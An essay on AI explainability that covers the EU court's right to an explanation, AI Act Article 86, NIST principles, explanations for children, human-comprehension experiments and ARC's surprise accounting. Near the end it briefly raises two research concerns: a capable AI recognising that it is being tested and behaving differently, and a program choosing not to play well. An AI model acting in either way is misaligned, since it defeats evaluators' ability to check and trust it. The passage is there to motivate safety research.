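The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". Its reasoning closely follows the argument from contesting a decision. The information is mainly meant to let people express their view of an automated decision and challenge it, and those rights cannot fully protect someone who cannot first understand the reasons for the decision.

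The Court then held that a firm can't satisfy the law by sending someone a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation. These would be the most faithful answers, but neither is concise and intelligible enough. A firm also can't be excused because its system is too complicated to explain. For a credit score, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much different data about them would have changed the result.

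The explanation must also be true. The Court required an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied", and it held that the firm must explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one CK had seen. The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be both comprehensible and faithful.

It is less clear how CK could find out whether an explanation was true. The Vienna court had appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the formula, the value the firm had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges of data that earn the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores the firm had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could test its account. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. CK is therefore entitled to an explanation she can understand, but she could not understand most of the material needed to check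 it. If a firm objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The regulator or court can call in an expert, but its task at that stage is to weigh secrecy against access, not to audit the score.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions that a machine takes alone. If a credit officer looks at the score and makes a real decision to refuse the loan, the applicant may fall outside it. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, fills part of this gap. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that an organisation based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and they must consider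 that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. (Article 14 separately covers what human overseers must be able to understand.) According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so Article 86 applies to the loan case.

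The start date is confusing. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) told Austrian consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI (text on EUR-Lex), a set of amendments that did not change Article 86 or the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the amendments postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, including the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). For lending and the other uses in the same list, those rules start on 2 December 2027.

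On a plain reading, then, Article 86 already applies, but the category it depends on does not yet. A rejected applicant would probably struggle to use the article before December 2027. Many may struggle afterwards too, because the amended Act exempts systems that were in service before that date unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply.

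Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right, so the GDPR still governs fully automated refusals. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that Article 86 may achieve little because it is secondary to the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. BEUC is more hopeful and thinks the Court's reading of "meaningful" in the GDPR should also apply to Article 86. In November 2024, before the article applied, a Bulgarian court asked the Court of Justice what the article entitles a consumer to learn from a service provider (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025).

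### NIST's "meaningful" principle

The United States has no general law like these, but its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021 as voluntary guidance. Under these principles, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. Each explanation should be "meaningful", which means that the people it is for can understand it, and should accurately reflect how the system reached the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in the output is high enough.

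NIST treats comprehensibility and faithfulness separately, calling them "meaningful" and "accurate". The reply CK received would do fairly well on meaningfulness and badly on accuracy, and the firm's formula would do the reverse. NIST also distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, since a system may correctly explain how it reached a wrong answer.

NIST's guidance gives less support than European law to the view that the affected person must understand the explanation. NIST asks whether an explanation suits its intended audience and expects different audiences to need different explanations. A bank could satisfy this principle by choosing its own engineers as the audience, leaving the applicant with nothing she can use. Under the GDPR, the bank cannot choose its audience, because it must inform the person whose data it processed.

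### Children as readers

Children use AI systems, and the law takes account of their particular needs as readers. Article 12 of the GDPR calls for plain language "in particular for any information addressed specifically to a child". Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2019) links this to Recital 58, which says such information should be in language so clear and plain "that the child can easily understand". ICO's *Transparency*, guidance from the British data regulator, also interprets Article 12 to mean that children must be able to access and understand what a service tells them. The ICO recommends wording suited to each age group, in "bite-sized chunks" at the moment when the service uses the child's information. It also recommends prompting children to talk to an adult at certain points, so it doesn't expect plain wording to be enough in every case. UNICEF's *Policy guidance on AI for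 children* (2021) extends the idea from privacy notices to AI systems in general, and asks developers to explain what a system does to children directly, in language that suits their age.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can work for readers this young. Melsión, Torre and colleagues (2021), in *Using Explainability to Help Children Understand Gender Bias in AI*, studied 78 children aged 10 to 14. The children used an image classifier that highlighted the parts of each picture behind its prediction, and they got better at recognising when a prediction was biased. But the researchers had built the system for teaching, and the parts of a picture are easier to point out than the factors in a credit score.

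The GDPR also aims to protect children by keeping them out of serious automated decisions. Under Recital 71, a fully automated decision that significantly affects someone "should not concern a child". The drafters evidently preferred this to relying on an explanation that a child could use to contest the decision.

All of these duties concern explanations addressed to children. No regulator or court discussed here defends the much stronger claim that every explanation of AI behaviour, whoever it is for, must be one that a child could follow, though the slogans about six-year-olds suggest it. The wording of Article 12 also counts against that claim, because it requires particular care when the reader is a child, which would be unnecessary if everything already had to be clear to a child.

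The child's test is of some use as a drafting exercise. A child has no reason to pretend to understand "adverse tradeline utilisation", and a writer who imagines a young reader will probably cut the phrase. As a standard for explanations, the test is too strict in some cases and too lax in others. An explanation of why a bank prefers long credit histories may need ideas about risk that the applicant has but a ten-year-old lacks. A ten-year-old can easily follow "you owe too much money", but that sentence may be nearly useless to the applicant.

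### A clear reason that does not help

Suppose a bank approves applicants who score 600 or more, and an applicant scores 590. The bank writes to her: "Your debt is too high." She understands this perfectly well. She spends her savings on paying the debt down, applies again, and gets another refusal, because paying it down added only 6 points. The model also counts her short credit history against her, and each further month of history is worth 1 point. If nothing else about her changes, her options are these:

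| What the applicant does | Points gained | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 590 | Refused |
| Pays down the debt | 6 | 596 | Refused |
| Waits 10 months | 10 | 600 | Approved |
| Pays down the debt and waits 4 months | 10 | 600 | Approved |

The letter was clear and true, since her debt did lower her score, but it led her to spend her savings for nothing. It also didn't help her challenge the decision. She might have had a good argument about her credit history, such as an account the bank had overlooked, and never learned that her credit history counted.

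A defender of the view can fairly reply that the woman who received the letter understood the sentence but not the decision. If comprehensibility depends on what readers can do afterwards, the letter failed, because she wrongly predicted what the bank would do next. Following the Court's suggestion in the Dun & Bradstreet case would also have exposed the problem. To tell her how far a change in her debt would have altered the result, the bank would have had to admit that paying the debt down was not enough.

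The critic can argue that the problem is worse with a larger model. The applicant's case depended on two facts, but a system that uses forty facts has 780 pairs of them, and any pair might be enough to reverse a refusal. The bank cannot list them all in a letter that anyone would read, so it has to leave out nearly all of them, possibly including the pair this applicant needed.

Defenders usually answer this by proposing explanations in layers. The bank puts a short statement at the top: "You scored 590 and needed 600. Your debt and your short credit history both lowered your score." Below that, it gives the applicant the table of options. A consumer adviser can ask for the full list of factors and points, and a regulator can examine the system and its data. Each reader can get as much detail as their time and training allow. This eases the conflict between completeness and plain language,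 because no single text has to be both complete and plain.

In a layered explanation, the bank chooses the top sentence. Many people will read no further, and the bank has an interest in what they conclude. It could write "Your debt is too high", which blames the applicant, or "We mark down people who have only recently started borrowing", which invites an argument about whether it should. Both could be accurate summaries of the same lower layers. An applicant who finds the top layer clear may also overestimate how well she understands the decision.

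She also cannot check that the layers agree, because that takes someone who can read the lowest one. She therefore still depends on a regulator or adviser, though the argument from contesting a decision was meant to make them less necessary. Her own understanding is useful in a way theirs can't be, as the mistaken default showed, but it doesn't protect her from a bank that summarises its system dishonestly.

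Some systems may have no accurate top layer. Suppose that paying down the debt adds 6 points for people with a short credit history and 14 for people with a long one. Then no single number describes how much her debt lowers her score. The bank can explain this in a sentence when only two facts are involved. But when thousands of facts all affect one another's weight, there may be no short statement that is both true and useful, and adding more layers underneath would not produce one.

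Defenders of the view then have to accept a partial explanation or give up the system. The House of Lords committee chose to give up the system, even if that meant losing some accuracy, and Robbins reached a similar conclusion about decisions that need explaining. The Court's refusal to accept complexity as an excuse also supports this conclusion. Taken strictly, that refusal means that a lender who can't truthfully explain a system in terms applicants can follow should not let it reject them on its own.

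## The view that the right reader depends on the purpose

The argument for the rejected applicant as the right reader was that she has to use the explanation to find errors and contest the decision. People in other positions use explanations for other tasks. Many researchers in explainable AI therefore think that an explanation can only be good for a particular reader with a particular task. On this view, the applicant is the right reader of a refusal letter, but no single reader is right for every explanation.

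### One classifier, three readers

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to check images of tissue for tumours. The engineer who maintains it worries that it has learned to spot the ink marks that pathologists leave on suspicious slides. Highlighting the parts of each image that affected its result could settle this in minutes. The doctor wants to know where the suspicious tissue is and how large it is, so that she can examine it and decide whether she agrees. The patient has to choose between surgery and waiting, and needs to know how often such findings are wrong.

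None of these explanations is a shortened version of another. A layered explanation, which gives every reader the same account at different depths, would not suit all these readers, because no amount of detail about ink would help the patient choose, and the patient's leaflet would not help the engineer find the fault.

Researchers in explainable AI were slow to recognise that the right reader depends on the purpose. Schmid and Wrede (2022), in *What is Missing in XAI So Far?*, recall that researchers at first expected highlighted images to make a system's decisions transparent to its users and win their trust. The highlights proved especially useful to developers, who could see when a model relied on quirks of its training data. Doctors and other experts need more than highlights, because they use explanations to make decisions and so care a great deal about faithfulness.

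Philosophers of science have also disagreed about whether an explanation depends on its reader. One older account treats an explanation as a logical deduction of what happened from general laws, without reference to a reader. Pragmatic accounts treat an explanation as an answer to somebody's question, so its quality depends on who asked and why. Besold and Uckelman take a pragmatic view of AI explanations, requiring that users can understand them and act on them. The philosopher Carlos Zednik distinguishes the questions that people in different roles ask about a system, and judges answers by whether they let those people do their jobs.

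Another philosopher, Andrés Páez, argues that the field should aim at understanding, which an explanation can produce without being strictly true. An underground railway map distorts distances, yet passengers use it to change trains correctly. Someone who puts faithfulness first will object that the map misleads anyone using it to decide whether to walk. The pragmatist can agree, since walking is a different purpose, but must then make sure readers know which purpose the map serves.

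### Understanding as a set of abilities

Saying that explanations should produce understanding is of little use if nobody can tell whether they have. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) notes that researchers broadly agree on this goal but know little about what forms understanding takes or how to measure it. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose defining understanding by what a person can do. They distinguish six kinds of ability and illustrate them with a system that ranks job applicants for a hiring manager.

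| Ability | In the hiring case | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | The manager reads the output as "April is ranked tenth" | Seldom tested, because most studies choose readers who know the format |
| Assess | April judges whether the system rejected her for an unacceptable reason | Choose between equally accurate systems that work in different ways |
| Predict | A careers consultant foresees that the system will rank April highly | State what the system will output for a new case |
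| Intervene | April improves her rank by changing her application, or a developer makes the system fairer | Say which facts would have to change to reverse a decision |
| Explain | The manager tells April why she got her rank | Find the source of a system's failures |
| Design | A developer specifies a system that is fair and accurate | Usually too demanding for an experiment |

The abilities tend to get harder further down the table, but there are exceptions. An engineer may be able to explain exactly how the system produced April's rank but not know enough about the job to assess whether the rank was sensible. Not every explanation should be aimed at the bottom row, either. April needs to assess one decision, whereas an outside auditor needs to predict whether the system will keep treating groups of applicants fairly.

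People can perform well on a test without understanding anything, for example by reciting an explanation or making lucky guesses. Speith and colleagues reply that a good test would require people to restate the explanation in their own words and predict many cases. They grant that someone may understand a system but lack the words to explain it, and say that they are offering a working definition for research, not a theory of what understanding is.

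The philosopher Maya Krishnan would rather drop the notion of understanding and work directly on fairness and the other things people want from AI. But a system can be fair without anyone being able to know it. April and the auditor would still need some way to find out, and for that they would need the abilities in the table.

### Michie's criteria and the first measurement

Donald Michie set a standard of this kind decades earlier. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) credits him with pointing out, in 1982, that machines and people may represent the same knowledge differently. Michie also wrote about a "human window", a range of programs that people can follow because the programs balance demands on memory and calculation.

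He then proposed three criteria for machine learning in 1988. A weak learner predicts better as it sees more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner can also teach those rules to people. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues observe in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* that definitions from the 1990s tended to keep only predictive accuracy, because it was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not.

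They modelled their own measure of comprehensibility on the reading tests that schools give children, in which pupils study a passage and then answer questions about it. If E is a set of examples, M(E) is the program that a machine learned from them, and S is a population of readers, then the machine is ultra-strong for S when

C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E).

C is again average accuracy on new cases. The left side is for people who have studied the program, and the right side is for people who have studied only the examples.

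To test this, Muggleton and colleagues had 43 cognitive science students imagine that they worked in a chemistry laboratory. The students saw lists of invented reactions and a few results for which pairs of substances gave off heat. The hidden rule had the same structure as "is a grandparent of": a pair gave off heat if a chain of exactly two reactions led from one substance to the other. Of the 22 students who had to look for the rule themselves, one found it. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7 on new pairs. They then saw the rules that a program had learned from the same results, and their average rose to 5.24.

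Practice can't account for most of this gain, because another 21 students who saw the rules without taking the earlier test averaged 4.33. But the low starting score may exaggerate the gain, because many students probably chose "don't know" rather than guessing. Five of the seven questions had a true-or-false answer, so guessing on those would get two or three right on average.

The students also had a good background in Prolog, the programming language in which the rules appeared. A companion study using four short Prolog programs about family relationships shows how much such background matters. In a pilot with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, who had a strong background in logic and Prolog, 13 answered every question correctly. Among 78 cognitive science students at Osnabrück who knew less Prolog, the average score on the hardest program was about 4.2 out of 7.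 Scores were higher on all four programs when the rules used familiar words such as "father" instead of meaningless labels, although the difference was clearly significant for only one program.

### Explanations that made people worse

If explanations can raise a reader's score, they might also lower it. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) defined the explanatory effect as the reader's score with an explanation minus the score without one, and looked for cases where it was negative.

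Their first attempts used noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect. They suspected that the adults already played too well to improve, and that pupils at a German middle school were overwhelmed by the information. So they disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns to occupy territories and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations are the same as in noughts and crosses, but few people notice.

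The main analysis covered 58 people from an online crowdsourcing site, 29 of whom saw explanations during training. These consisted of text and pictures derived from rules that a program had learned, and they showed why a move was right or wrong. Both groups learned which moves were correct. They then chose moves in positions that they could win in one, two or three turns:

| Position | Effect of the explanations |
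|---|---|
| Win in one turn | No observable effect |
| Win in two turns | Better than the group without explanations (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three turns | Worse (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. An explanation does not help if the rule takes as much mental effort to apply as solving the problem unaided, which was the case for wins in one turn. It does harm if the rule is too complex for people to learn whole. They measure complexity by the number of different programs that a learner might have to search through:

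mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ.

Here n is the number of clauses in the program, p is the number of basic concepts it can use, m is the number of templates for a clause, and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. In the Island Game m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible programs by 32. There are about a million possible programs with four clauses. The rule for winning in three turns has seven clauses, and there are about 34 billion possible programs of that length.

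Participants' written descriptions of their strategies suggested that online workers could manage about two clauses and university students about four. Players who tried to learn the seven-clause rule seem to have picked up only part of it, and players did worse with part of a strategy than with none. This explanation is plausible, but the estimates of what people can manage came from the same experiment whose results they are used to explain. The analysis also excluded people with unusually high or low starting scores, and the student sample was too small to confirm the pattern.

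Readers' understanding also depends on what they have already learned. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022), people with no background in programming learned to sort objects by weight by comparing them in pairs. Those who learned to merge two ordered rows before learning to sort became better at sorting than those who learned to sort first. Some of them rediscovered an efficient method that programmers use, which is to sort small groups and then merge them. A single comprehensibility score for "novices" would hide this difference.

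### Explanations written by language models

For these early studies, people had to write explanation templates by hand for each new subject, which was slow. Language models can now write the explanations, and Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn from them in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*.

The task was to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A rule-learning program worked out the strategy, two language models translated its rules into English, and a third combined their accounts into one explanation. The best test is the one that comes closest to dividing the suspects in half. If p is the share of suspects in the smaller group, the score for a test is

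H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A test that divides eight suspects four and four scores 1, and one that divides them two and six scores about 0.81. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the best test available in each problem scored 1.

Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned without explanations, 62 read explanations from the language models and 42 read short ones by experts. They all then looked for faults in circuits and blockages in water pipes, and searched for a number in an ordered list. The explanations made no significant difference to performance on any of the three tasks. Yet language models acting as judges had rated the generated explanations above the handwritten templates from earlier studies, including templates that had helped people learn.

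Among the 56 people who did best on their first problem, however, the experts' explanations led to much better results on circuits than the generated explanations or no explanation. Ai and colleagues think the generated explanations were too long and that the AI judges did not lower their scores for length. They call the result for this group exploratory because they divided the participants by ability only in a follow-up analysis.

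The language models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind current ones, so its results do not show how well current models can teach. The warning about AI judges is likely to stay relevant for longer, because a high rating from a judge that has no trouble with long explanations is weak evidence that an explanation will work for readers who struggle with them. In August 2026 *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposed ultra-strong learning as a central objective for AI systems that do research, and added that different scientists may need different explanations. Testing this would require trials with the scientists themselves.

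In all of these experiments, unlike with most explanations of AI, the machine's knowledge was already a set of rules, so researchers could compare the explanation with the thing it explained. Even in the 2025 study, the language models were explaining another program's rules, not their own behaviour.

### Predicting what a system will do

Researchers can test explanations of an opaque system by having readers predict its output. In one version, readers see a new case with its explanation and say what the system will decide. In another, they study explanations during training and then predict new cases without them, so the explanation cannot reveal the answer. Saralajew, Shaker and colleagues (2022) report in *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI* that some explanation methods helped in experiments of both types. A different experiment, which measured how accurately people made their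 own predictions with advice from an AI, found no benefit from explanations.

Averages can hide where an explanation fails. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each fact about a case pushed the system towards its decision. They found that people understood SHAP's explanations significantly less well for cases near the boundary between two decisions. A loan applicant who narrowly missed approval is such a case, and she is also the person who could most easily change the outcome.

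Prediction tests have a more basic limit. Readers may predict a system badly because the explanation is poor or because the system is better at the task than they are. Saralajew and colleagues therefore suggest showing an expert answers from people and from the system, without saying which is which, and comparing how often the expert accepts each. The expert only needs to be able to evaluate an answer, not produce one. For example, someone with a mild colour deficiency may struggle to find a number hidden in coloured dots, but confirm it quickly once an explanation highlights where it is. This is a proposal, and its results would depend heavily on how carefully the expert checks, since a careless expert would accept anything plausible.

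Readers may also want to solve a problem of their own rather than predict the system. Herm, Wanner and colleagues (2021), in *I DON'T GET IT, BUT IT SEEMS VALID!*, asked 165 people how explainable they found several machine-learning models, one of them with added explanations. They also tested what participants remembered and whether they could apply it to new problems, in three scenarios with different stakes. Participants showed better comprehension and problem-solving with the added explanations than with the other models. Collecting ratings and test results from the same people is good practice, because readers can feel that they understand when they do not.

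### Choosing the easiest reader

The view that the right reader depends on the purpose can become an excuse for choosing a favourable test. A company that has to show its explanations work could test them on its own engineers and report an excellent score. The Prolog programs would have looked almost perfectly comprehensible if the test had included only the Imperial College students. In the 2025 study, explanations didn't help readers overall, but a company selling the expert-written ones could truthfully advertise a large benefit among the 56 readers who started well. A company could also test an easier ability, such as whether April can read her rank rather than whether she can tell if it was fair.

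Defenders reply that the company can't choose which readers or which ability to test, because both depend on who will rely on the explanation and what they need to be able to do with it. If the company uses an explanation to justify a rejection to April, it has to test that explanation on applicants like her, and the engineers' scores are irrelevant. Speith and colleagues work in this direction, starting from an aim such as fairness and deriving who must be able to do what. They want especially robust tests where the company gains from misleading its readers. Researchers can make cheating harder by naming the readers, the task and the comparison group before the trial, and then reporting everyone's results.

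When the purpose is agreed, this answers the charge of picking easy readers, but the company can still dispute the purpose. It can say that its explanations are for debugging and that it owes April nothing. The purpose-relative view doesn't show that this is wrong. To show that, we need a claim about what people deserve, like the one in European law about people affected by automated decisions. The experiments can then show whether an explanation gives April what she is owed.

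The company might also name a purpose that involves no human reader, such as letting a smaller AI check each ranking before it goes out. If the purpose decides who has to understand the explanation, it is hard to see why an AI should be ruled out as the reader.

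## The view that a good explanation needs no human reader

Some researchers think the quality of an explanation does not depend on any reader, whether a person or a smaller AI reading on people's behalf. On their view, an explanation is good if it accounts for what a system does and supports correct predictions of what the system will do next. Human understanding is a separate benefit, and people may be unable to understand explanations of the most complex systems.

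### The case for leaving the reader out

Suppose a bank has two explanations of its lending system. One is a page of plain English that lets a reader correctly predict 80 per cent of the system's decisions. The other is a file of ten million numbers that nobody can read, but a program can use it to predict 99.9 per cent of the decisions, including those about kinds of applicant new to the system. A rejected applicant has good reason to want the page. But calling the page the better account of the system because people can read it makes the quality of an explanation depend on people's abilities.

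Predicting single decisions can't be the only test of an explanation, because a copy of the system would predict every one of them. The copy would reveal a rare fault only if somebody happened to feed it an application that triggers the fault. Defenders of this view therefore want explanations that support conclusions about all inputs at once.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches how to make powerful AI systems do what people intend, has taken this idea furthest. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that a human-comprehensible explanation is probably much harder to find than just any explanation. An explanation of a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) might itself have 175 billion parameters. Nobody could read it, but a computer might be able to search for it while the model trains. In the discussion of *A bird's eye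 view of ARC's research* (2024), Jacob Hilton, ARC's head of research, adds that advanced AI systems will have concepts that people have no words for, and that current systems may already have them. An explanation in human words would then have to leave something out.

ARC mainly wants explanations to estimate the chance of rare disasters. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical model that causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the chance of catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Testers running the model on random inputs would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to see a catastrophe, whereas somebody who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each from a few million runs and multiply the estimates. People can follow that structure, but ARC expects most of the structure in large models to be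 far more complicated, and accepts that an explanation may be as incomprehensible to humans as the model itself.

### Proofs about small networks

The strictest explanation that needs no human reader is a formal proof, since a computer can check it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how accurate 151 very small transformers were. They had trained these models, which are the type of neural network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right 99.92 per cent of the time.

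The researchers first worked out how the models did it. Each model pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to most. They used this account to write 102 proof strategies, each of which guarantees that a model's accuracy is at least a certain figure. A good proof is short, measured by how many arithmetic operations a computer needs to carry it out, and its guarantee is close to the true accuracy. These are three of the strategies:

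| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it checks all 16.8 million inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.92% | About 1 billion |
| The model's division into three parts | About 34 million | 95.3% | About 16,000 |
| The full account of how the model works | About 2 million | 70.2% | About 8,000 |

Gross and colleagues concluded that shorter proofs seem both to require and to provide more understanding of the mechanism. They measured understanding by counting the numbers that someone would still have to fill in by observing the model, assuming the account behind the proof is right (last column), and did not test any readers. They also found that, among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be tighter when the model more closely matched the simplified account of it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends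 the method for grading explanations of a network's mechanism on accuracy and simplicity together.

People in this study still had to understand the models before they could write the short proofs. The results suggest that a score that involves no human reader can track human understanding in a tiny network. They don't show that a computer could find the explanations unaided, and Gross and colleagues say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

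The guarantee of 70 per cent also shows why ARC, which funded the study, does not expect proofs to work for large networks. Every simplification of a model introduces small errors, and a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. When the researchers simplified several of a model's components separately, the errors they had to allow for were orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. This is much more likely to happen in a network with many layers.

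### What a heuristic explanation is

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* attributes the difficulty of proving things about networks to the difficulty of proving that something has no hidden structure. The digits of π look random, and mathematicians expect each digit to turn up a tenth of the time, but no one has proved it. Similarly, the leftover errors in a network probably don't combine to ruin its accuracy, but a proof has to rule that out.

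A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate based on the structure found so far, on the assumption that there is no other. For example, if the digits of π are treated as random, each possible value of a digit has a one in ten chance. If somebody finds a pattern in the digits, the estimate changes. ARC hopes to reach dependable conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure, without having to allow for every structure that could exist.

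Researchers who study the insides of neural networks already reason like this. If one unit of an image-recognition network responds to curves and feeds its signal to a later unit, they would normally conclude that it helps the later unit detect curves. Proving this would require showing that no third unit cancels the signal, but they assume no such unit exists unless they see signs of one.

Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, drafted a heuristic explanation of the same kind of model that Gross and colleagues studied. Its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did. But an estimate can be too high, whereas a valid proof guarantees a minimum accuracy.

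### Scoring an explanation in bits

ARC scores a heuristic explanation by how surprising the behaviour still is to somebody who has the explanation. It calls this surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The score is measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The first term goes up each time the explanation relies on something that could have been otherwise, and the second measures what the explanation fails to account for. A lower total is better. Like other modern versions of Occam's razor, the score prevents an explanation from doing well by adding unlimited complexity to get a perfect fit.

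ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each either TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. All the inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate combines their results. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit always outputs TRUE.

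With no explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a coin toss and carries one bit of surprise. Eight binary inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible settings, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

The first observation is that the final gate is an OR gate, which takes 1 bit to specify because it could have been an AND gate. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, which lowers the surprise of each output to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The total for 256 outputs is about 106.25 bits.

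The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, and the two connections in each could have been the same or different, so the pattern takes 15 bits to specify.

Because of this pattern, the two halves tend to disagree. In the first layer, the paired signals are exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. If we still treat the choice between AND and OR as random, the correlation halves at each layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125, because the opposition survives only when two paired gates are of different types. The chance that the final gate outputs TRUE is now 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, and the remaining surprise of the 256 outputs is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125), or about 91.17 bits.

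Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Describing this takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's law, "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE, and no surprise remains about its output.

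| Explanation so far | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise of the behaviour given it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Plus the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Plus the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The NOT gates improved the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but without them the last step would not have worked. A computer search for explanations that kept only the steps with an obvious benefit might have stopped at 107.

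This calculation doesn't depend on whether a person can follow the explanation. Anyone who knows what the gates do can follow this one because the circuit is small, but the total would still be 23 bits if nobody could. ARC accepts the implication that if a network has memorised a list of facts, and no other explanation scores better than a table of those facts, then the table is a good enough explanation.

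The score also gives some idea of when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC compares the total surprise with how much selection went into producing the behaviour, and if the two match, there is no reason to expect one. The circuit's designer had chosen the top half at random, made a reversed copy for the bottom half and joined the two with an OR gate, so there was no further pattern to find.

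It is less clear how to count bits for a real network. Counting 1 bit for the final gate assumes that AND and OR were the only options and equally likely. A longer list of possible gates would give a higher count. This is the old problem that simplicity depends on the choice of language. Hilton calls surprise accounting an informal framework with many missing details.

### Relying on a tested record

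Some philosophers would also do without human understanding, but they rely on testing rather than on a different kind of explanation. Maya Krishnan, for example, proposes dropping the notion of understanding and working directly on goals such as fairness. Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) compares AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. London argues that where our knowledge of causes is patchy, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and check that it is accurate. His argument would favour using the program that recognises cardiac arrests in emergency calls, even though it gives no reasons.

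Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made a similar case for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). No one can follow every step of a large simulation, but they hold that we can be justified in believing its results if the process is reliable, meaning it gives the right result most of the time. They look for evidence of reliability in formal checks of the program, whether its results hold up when conditions change, the record of similar simulations, and expert judgement.

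This argument is strong when new cases resemble the tested ones. But a capable AI, unlike a drug in a clinical trial, may be able to tell that it is being tested, and ARC warns that a highly intelligent system may not fall for testers' traps. ARC's methods therefore never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, a rule that London's doctors would find very restrictive. Even if a model has behaved well on a hundred random inputs, someone using ARC's kind of estimate can't conclude from this that it behaves well in general.

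ARC still needs a reason to trust its estimates, and so far it relies in large part on their record in tests. When its researchers developed a new method, they checked the results against about 17 billion random runs. The method is a fixed piece of mathematics, so it cannot detect a test and behave differently. London's approach may therefore be sound for the tools that explain an AI, even if it is unsafe for the AI itself.

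### Choosing the question

A critic can reply that this only changes where human understanding is needed, because someone must still decide which behaviour to explain and whether to believe the answer.

A reader of Christiano (2026), *Returning to ARC*, asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and has returned to run it, answered that it should let a computer estimate how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing out many games. He said it would not let anyone explain the rules of chess to a human. If the program sometimes chose not to play well, the estimated chance of winning would fall, even though the word "trying" would appear nowhere in the explanation.

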